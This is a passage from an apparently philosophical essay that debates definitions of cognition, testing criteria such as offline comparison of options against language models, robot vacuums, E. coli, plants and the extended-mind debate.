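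Sceptics have asked for this kind of causal evidence and not found it in research on the cerebellum. The internal state stands for a word the model hasn't written yet, and changing that state changes the words leading up to that point. By Clark's definition, that makes the state a strong stand-in. The two possible endings also suggest a choice between alternatives. But the experiment doesn't show that the model predicted how each line would turn out and chose on that basis. The first line could have activated both rhymes, and the model could have used the more strongly activated one.

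Models that write out their reasoning before they answer often compare options explicitly. Asked how to get a sofa through a narrow door, the model may reject two ways of carrying it before it suggests removing the legs. The text serves as a surrogate, like the carpenter's drawing, because the model reads what it has written and continues from there. But we can't assume that the written reasons determine the answer. To find out, researchers would have to change one of the reasons and see whether the answer changes, as the Anthropic team did with the rhyme.

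### A model of the world without the world

Grush's 1997 definition requires a cognitive agent to be able to couple to either the real environment or a model of it. If both must be possible for the same environment, a language model that gives advice about sofas fails, because it has never been in contact with a sofa and can't carry anything through the doorways it describes. *Computational Thinkers* sums up the view as "coupling+ offline use = cognition", and on this reading the language model lacks the coupling.

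But we could also take a system's environment to be whatever it acts on. Language models now often work as agents that write a program, run it, read the error messages and revise it. The agent's changes affect what the program does, and the resulting errors affect what the agent changes next. If the agent also considers two possible repairs and rejects one because it would break something else, the agent seems to meet both parts of Grush's definition with respect to the program. A strict reader could object that this coupling isn't *fluent*, since the program stays the same between edits, while a fielder has to respond to a ball that keeps moving.

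I think the broader reading is better, because people also reason about things they have no contact with. A historian can compare the routes Hannibal might have taken to Italy, although she and Hannibal can't interact. The definition can reasonably require only that an agent is coupled to something. If it required coupling to everything the agent thinks about, it would exclude most thinking about history and astronomy.

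Still, the historian knows from experience what it is like to climb a hill in the cold, and this may affect how she understands what she reads. Cayol and Nazir (2020), in *Why Language Processing Recruits Modality Specific Brain Regions*, propose that when people process language, they use emulators of their own actions to retrieve memories that help them model the situation described. A language model has no body from which to learn such emulators. But Cayol and Nazir consider these only one of several partly redundant sources of information, and note that damage to the relevant brain areas doesn't necessarily erase people's knowledge of words. On their account, a system without emulators would lack one source of information about a cold climb but might get much of the same information in other ways.

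Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues, including Clark, made the stronger claim in 2024 that generative AI systems learn passively from data, while a living organism has to predict and control what it will sense as a result of its actions. By acting, the organism keeps testing its model against the world, which they consider essential for genuine understanding.

One reply is that the contrast is less sharp than it was, since many AI agents now act and learn from the results. Another is that a system can learn a useful model from other agents' contact with an environment, as Dreamer 4 shows. It needed some recordings that included players' actions, but it acquired most of its knowledge by watching, and it could then act successfully in a complicated game. Pezzulo and colleagues could accept this and say that usefulness isn't understanding, but they would then need a test for understanding that doesn't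 depend only on how the system learned.

### Can a vacuum cleaner think?

Some robot vacuum cleaners build a map of a home, plan a route across it, and plan again when they run into a chair. If such a machine compares possible routes before it sets off, there is a good case that it meets the strict criterion. *E. coli* does not meet it, and some critics think a criterion must be wrong if it includes a household appliance but excludes a living organism.

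Clark and Grush could answer that they wanted some robots to qualify, and that calling a machine cognitive doesn't imply that it is alive or conscious. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats cognition as an honour. But Clark supported the criterion partly by appeal to the intuition that a sunflower tracking the sun isn't cognitive. Many people will find it just as obvious that a robot vacuum cleaner isn't cognitive, so he would need a reason to trust the first intuition but not the second.

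Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) argue in *The Problem of Meaning* that things have meaning for an organism because it has to keep itself going, and its needs determine what is relevant to it. A robot that plans with an internal model has to find out which of the many things it knows are relevant at each moment, and they argue that nobody has managed to build this sensitivity into such a model. A correlation between the model and the world isn't enough, since it doesn't make anything matter to the robot.

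This argument combines a practical problem with a philosophical one. The practical problem is how a machine can find what is relevant without searching through everything it knows. DreamerV3 did this in *Minecraft* when it learned which of the many objects and actions lead to a diamond, and a coding agent does it when it finds the few lines responsible for an error. These systems still make mistakes about relevance, but their performance no longer supports the view that planning with a learned model can't handle it.

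The philosophical problem remains, because people chose these systems' goals. Mel decided where MURPHY should reach, and DreamerV3 pursued diamonds because its developers rewarded it for the steps that led to them. Neither system would have suffered if it had failed. But people can also plan for goals that aren't their own. An accountant who compares two ways of arranging a client's taxes is thinking, even if she gains nothing from the result. Kiverstein and colleagues could reply that she learned to think while looking after her own needs. Every person learns this way, but that doesn't show that every thinker must.

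They leave open the possibility that nonliving things could have goals of their own. Following earlier work by enactivists, they suggest building robots that form self-sustaining habits of sensing and moving, and then act to preserve those habits. Barandiaran and Moreno's web of habits in the nervous system is a similar idea. Such a robot could have something at stake without a metabolism, but it might never consider an option before acting. MURPHY considers options but has nothing at stake, so the two requirements are independent. Anyone who wants to exclude the vacuum cleaner has to require that a system have something at stake as well as decoupled thought.

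## Does it matter where the line is drawn?

Two people could agree about how a robot vacuum cleaner plans its route and still disagree about whether the robot is cognitive. Much of the argument over bacteria is similar. Gough points out that van Duijn and colleagues identify cognition with sensorimotor control, Corcoran and colleagues with considering alternatives, and Kiverstein and Sims with allostatic control, yet none of them seems to deny that the other capacities exist. Biologists can investigate how each capacity arose, and calling one of them "cognition" adds nothing to the explanation.

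Kiverstein and Sims worry that a narrow definition of cognition leads people to underestimate simple organisms. Gough replies by imagining a theorist who applies the word "cognitive" only to creatures that consciously seek information. If a bacterium sought information without being conscious, this theorist could be astonished by it and still not call it cognitive, just as someone can admire a sophisticated robot without calling it alive.

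Part of the dispute is about how organisms work, such as whether *E. coli* selects actions by their expected free energy, whether people imagine with internal models and whether peas can learn what a breeze predicts. Researchers could agree on all the answers and still disagree about where cognition begins.

### The same bacterium under two definitions

*E. coli* makes a good test because biologists understand its behaviour so well. Suppose two biologists know the same experiments, but one adopts Corcoran and colleagues' definition and the other adopts Kiverstein and Sims's. Both would make these predictions:

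- If the concentration of food jumps and then stays the same, a cell will tumble less for a while and then return to its usual rate.
- If a mutation removes the enzymes that attach and detach methyl groups, the cell will no longer return to its usual rate in this way, because it can't update its record of past concentrations.
- If the bacteria get warmer while oxygen is plentiful, they will cut back aerobic respiration.
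- If warmth comes before an increase in oxygen for many generations, their descendants will stop doing this.

All four predictions come from biochemistry and natural selection, and neither definition adds to them. The two biologists could also agree on how to test whether a cell ever delays a tumble to learn which of two environments it is in. If it did, the first biologist would start calling the cell cognitive, as the second already does.

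Two biologists who define "cognitive" differently would form different expectations if a colleague told them only that a newly discovered microbe was cognitive. One would expect it to compare possible actions, while the other would expect it only to prepare for conditions it had not yet met. Using the word without a shared definition can therefore mislead people, even though the choice of definition doesn't change any fact about *E. coli*.

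Allen (2017), in *On (not) defining cognition*, describes how researchers hesitated to say that bacteria have memory. In 1972, Macnab and Koshland studied *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli* that steers in much the same way. They suddenly raised the concentration of an attractive chemical around some tumbling bacteria. Although the concentration was the same everywhere, the bacteria began to swim steadily, each in whatever direction it had been heading, so they must have been comparing the present concentration with an earlier one. Macnab and Koshland called this "memory", in quotation marks. By 2008, researchers working on another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, had dropped the quotation marks and proposed measuring bacterial memory systematically, but the 1972 experiment is equally good evidence whichever way the word is written.

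### Can a science do without a definition?

Gough thinks cognitive scientists don't need a mark of the cognitive to tell them what to study, though many philosophers want one for that reason. Geologists first studied the Earth, then took on the Moon's craters when they found that their methods for analysing layers of rock also worked there. Physicists made progress partly by giving up the idea that their subject was matter moving and colliding. Cognitive scientists at first said little about emotion or consciousness, and added these topics as they found similarities with what they already studied. A strict definition adopted in the 1950s might have excluded both topics.

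Allen makes a similar case from biology. Biologists study viruses with many of the methods they use on cells, whether or not viruses count as alive. Marine mammalogists study both porpoises and polar bears, and would gain nothing from a theory of what makes something a marine mammal. Allen recommends a "relaxed pluralism", in which researchers choose different targets and concentrate on specific capacities they can model and test, such as memory and decision-making. For example, similar models of mutual inhibition describe how groups of neurons interact and how a swarm of honeybees chooses a nest site. Researchers found this by studying bees, without first deciding whether a swarm has cognition.

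People have the same kind of dispute about specific capacities, such as whether a bacterium really remembers or a slime mould really decides. Allen answers that for specific capacities there are at least tested models to compare. If the model that explains one system's memory also explains another's, the two systems have something in common, whatever we call it.

Facchin (2023), in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, argues that nobody can provide a mark of the cognitive at present. He says philosophers want a mark that identifies all and only the cognitive systems, shows which research traditions are worth pursuing, and settles which disciplines belong to cognitive science and so deserve its funding. Everyday intuitions vary too much to provide one. In one Swiss survey, 44 per cent of people thought robots were genuinely intelligent and 56 per cent thought they were not. Experiments don't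 settle the matter either, because people who believe in internal representations and people who don't can usually interpret the same results in their own terms.

Facchin argues that combining the existing definitions won't work because some contradict each other. Even researchers who share a theory can disagree, as the two groups using active inference do. He also notices that people tend to favour definitions that suit their own subject. Philosophers who write about microbes and plants prefer undemanding ones. Roboticists know that very simple machines can move around skilfully, so they prefer demanding definitions, which let them say that only certain robots think.

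Facchin allows that the research traditions may one day merge and produce an agreed definition. But anyone content to wait for this must believe that cognitive science can manage without one in the meantime, and so has little reason to look for one now. He also warns that waiting has risks, because the way funds are distributed can help or harm a science's development. This is a problem for Gough too, since he relies on research in cognitive science to discover the field's boundaries, and research can't show that a topic is relevant if nobody funds it.

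Gough still sees a use for a general description of cognition. It can introduce newcomers to the field, summarize current research, and help people in different disciplines work together. Allen's example is "adaptive information processing". A microbiologist and a psychologist can both accept this phrase and compare their results, even if they disagree about what it covers. A definition that required comparing alternatives would give them less reason to talk. It would also give newcomers the impression that an open question had been settled. Gough accepts that a description can be too vague to be informative, but he distrusts attempts to make it precise by adding principles, because people can pick principles that justify the answer they had already chosen.

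### A description that rivals can share

Akagi (2017), in *Rethinking the Problem of Cognition*, argues that a good description of cognition should preserve the experts' disagreement. It should clearly apply to the cases they all accept, clearly not apply to those they all reject, and be open to dispute in the cases they dispute. Akagi (2021), in *Cognition as the sensitive management of an agent's behavior*, proposes such a description, on which a process is cognitive if it is part of a mechanism that belongs to an agent, is sensitive to the agent's circumstances, and manages the agent's behaviour. Which systems qualify depends on how broadly researchers interpret three of these terms.

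| Term | A narrow interpretation | A broad interpretation | A disputed case that the broad one helps to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs to an agent | Is part of an organism's body | Regularly helps anything that has goals | A robot that collects drink cans |
| Sensitive to circumstances | Represents them, without relying on conventions as written words do | Transforms information about them | The tubes in a cricket's body that help it locate a mate by sound |
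| Behaviour | Visible bodily movement at roughly the speed of an animal's | Also includes the directed movements of plants or microbes | The leaves of *Lavatera cretica*, or bacteria that follow the Earth's magnetic field |

The scheme shows that two people who argue about plants may really be disagreeing about what counts as behaviour. Akagi thinks philosophers have neglected this question because they have focused on representation.

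The strict criterion is harder to fit into Akagi's scheme. Akagi treats Calvo's old requirement, that a system must represent absent things, as one interpretation of "sensitivity". But comparing options has more to do with how a mechanism manages behaviour, and Akagi does not allow the meaning of "manages" to vary. He also lists face recognition among the cases that everyone accepts as cognitive, though someone who counts only episodes of offline reasoning would reject it. The scheme could accommodate this view if it allowed different interpretations of "manages", but face recognition would then become a disputed case.

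Buckner's *A property cluster theory of cognition* (2015) offers another alternative to a strict definition. Comparative psychologists use various tests to distinguish cognition in animals from mere association. Buckner proposes that cognition is the kind of process that has the properties these tests measure, and that these properties occur together because of how the brain works. No single property is essential, so an animal that never compared alternatives could still be cognitive if it had enough of the other properties.

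Allen doubts that such a cluster would mean much. Radios, electronic fuel injection and adjustable wing mirrors also tend to occur together, because car makers put them in the same cars and run them off the same electrical system. Facchin objects that a cluster leaves borderline cases, so it can't do the three jobs that philosophers want a mark to do. That matters only to someone who wants a sharp boundary. Buckner's proposal has the advantage of being testable. If animals that passed one of the tests were no more likely to pass the others, there would be no cluster to call cognition.

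### How definitions affect research

Akagi agrees that cognitive scientists can do much of their work without a definition, but he thinks the comparison with biology is misleading. Biologists keep studying viruses even if a definition of life excludes them, whereas some philosophers have used definitions of cognition to argue that whole lines of research are mistaken.

The best-known case is the dispute over the extended mind. In 1998, Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, an imaginary man with a poor memory who relies on a notebook, and argued that the notebook is part of his memory. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa responded in 2001 with a mark of the cognitive that excludes the notebook. They required representations whose content doesn't derive from something else, whereas written words get their meaning from people's conventions. They concluded that research into cognition outside the head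 was misguided. Mark Rowlands later defended such research with a different mark, on which a cognitive process handles information and belongs to a subject. A psychologist who followed Adams and Aizawa would model Otto alone, while one who followed Rowlands might include the notebook.

Allen suggests asking instead whether the models that explain an ordinary person's memory also explain how Otto uses his notebook. In some ways they probably wouldn't, because people usually remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, while a notebook preserves the middle just as well. But any explanation of how Otto finds an address has to mention the notebook. A psychologist can use both facts without relying on a mark of the cognitive.

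Gough thinks Adams and Aizawa (2010) also have a practical worry that cognitive science could become too broad to remain a coherent field if it covers everything people think with. He would like philosophers to argue about such risks directly, because a definition only hides them.

Definitions also affect what researchers accept as evidence. Facchin observes that the two sides rarely dispute each other's experiments, but often dispute whether the results are relevant to cognition. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that artificial neural networks could show at most how a brain implements cognition. Anyone who agreed could ignore the networks when studying thinking. Similarly, someone who accepts the strict criterion may regard research on how fielders catch balls as useful background, while an enactivist will regard it as central.

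Researchers can be guided by assumptions about cognition that they have never stated. *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, 2026) argues that cognitive scientists have long taken for granted that cognition stays within the limits of what a computer could calculate, and so have looked for traits they can describe as computable functions. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands think that life and cognition may not wholly obey these limits, and want researchers to examine other possibilities. Whether or not they are right about computation, doing without definitions carries a similar risk, because an unstated assumption can narrow research just as a definition can and is harder to criticise.

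Funding is the most practical reason to care about the boundary. Akagi says that if plant cognition isn't real, nobody should fund research on it. That doesn't seem to follow, because the attempt to repeat the pea experiment will provide evidence on whether plants learn by association, even if plants turn out not to be cognitive.

*Why studying plant cognition is valuable, even if plants aren't cognitive* (Colaço, 2022) defends such research more generally. It argues that many supporters of plant cognition are proposing hypotheses about what cognition might be. Lee describes an impasse in which each side of the plant debate relies on a background theory that the other rejects. Colaço's argument suggests a way out, because both sides can test a hypothesis without first agreeing that it is true.

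Lyon, for example, defines memory as the ability to keep information for any length of time greater than zero. This leaves out most of what psychologists mean by human memory, but it groups people with bacteria, so researchers can investigate what else they have in common. Colaço points to the controversial idea that molecules inside human neurons store memories, as well as the connections between neurons. Research on this idea overlaps with research on memory in single cells, so a discovery about one could help explain the other. He thinks that unless researchers can find connections like this, calling plants and microbes cognitive means only that they are worth studying. If researchers can't, he says, they should change direction or give up the programme.
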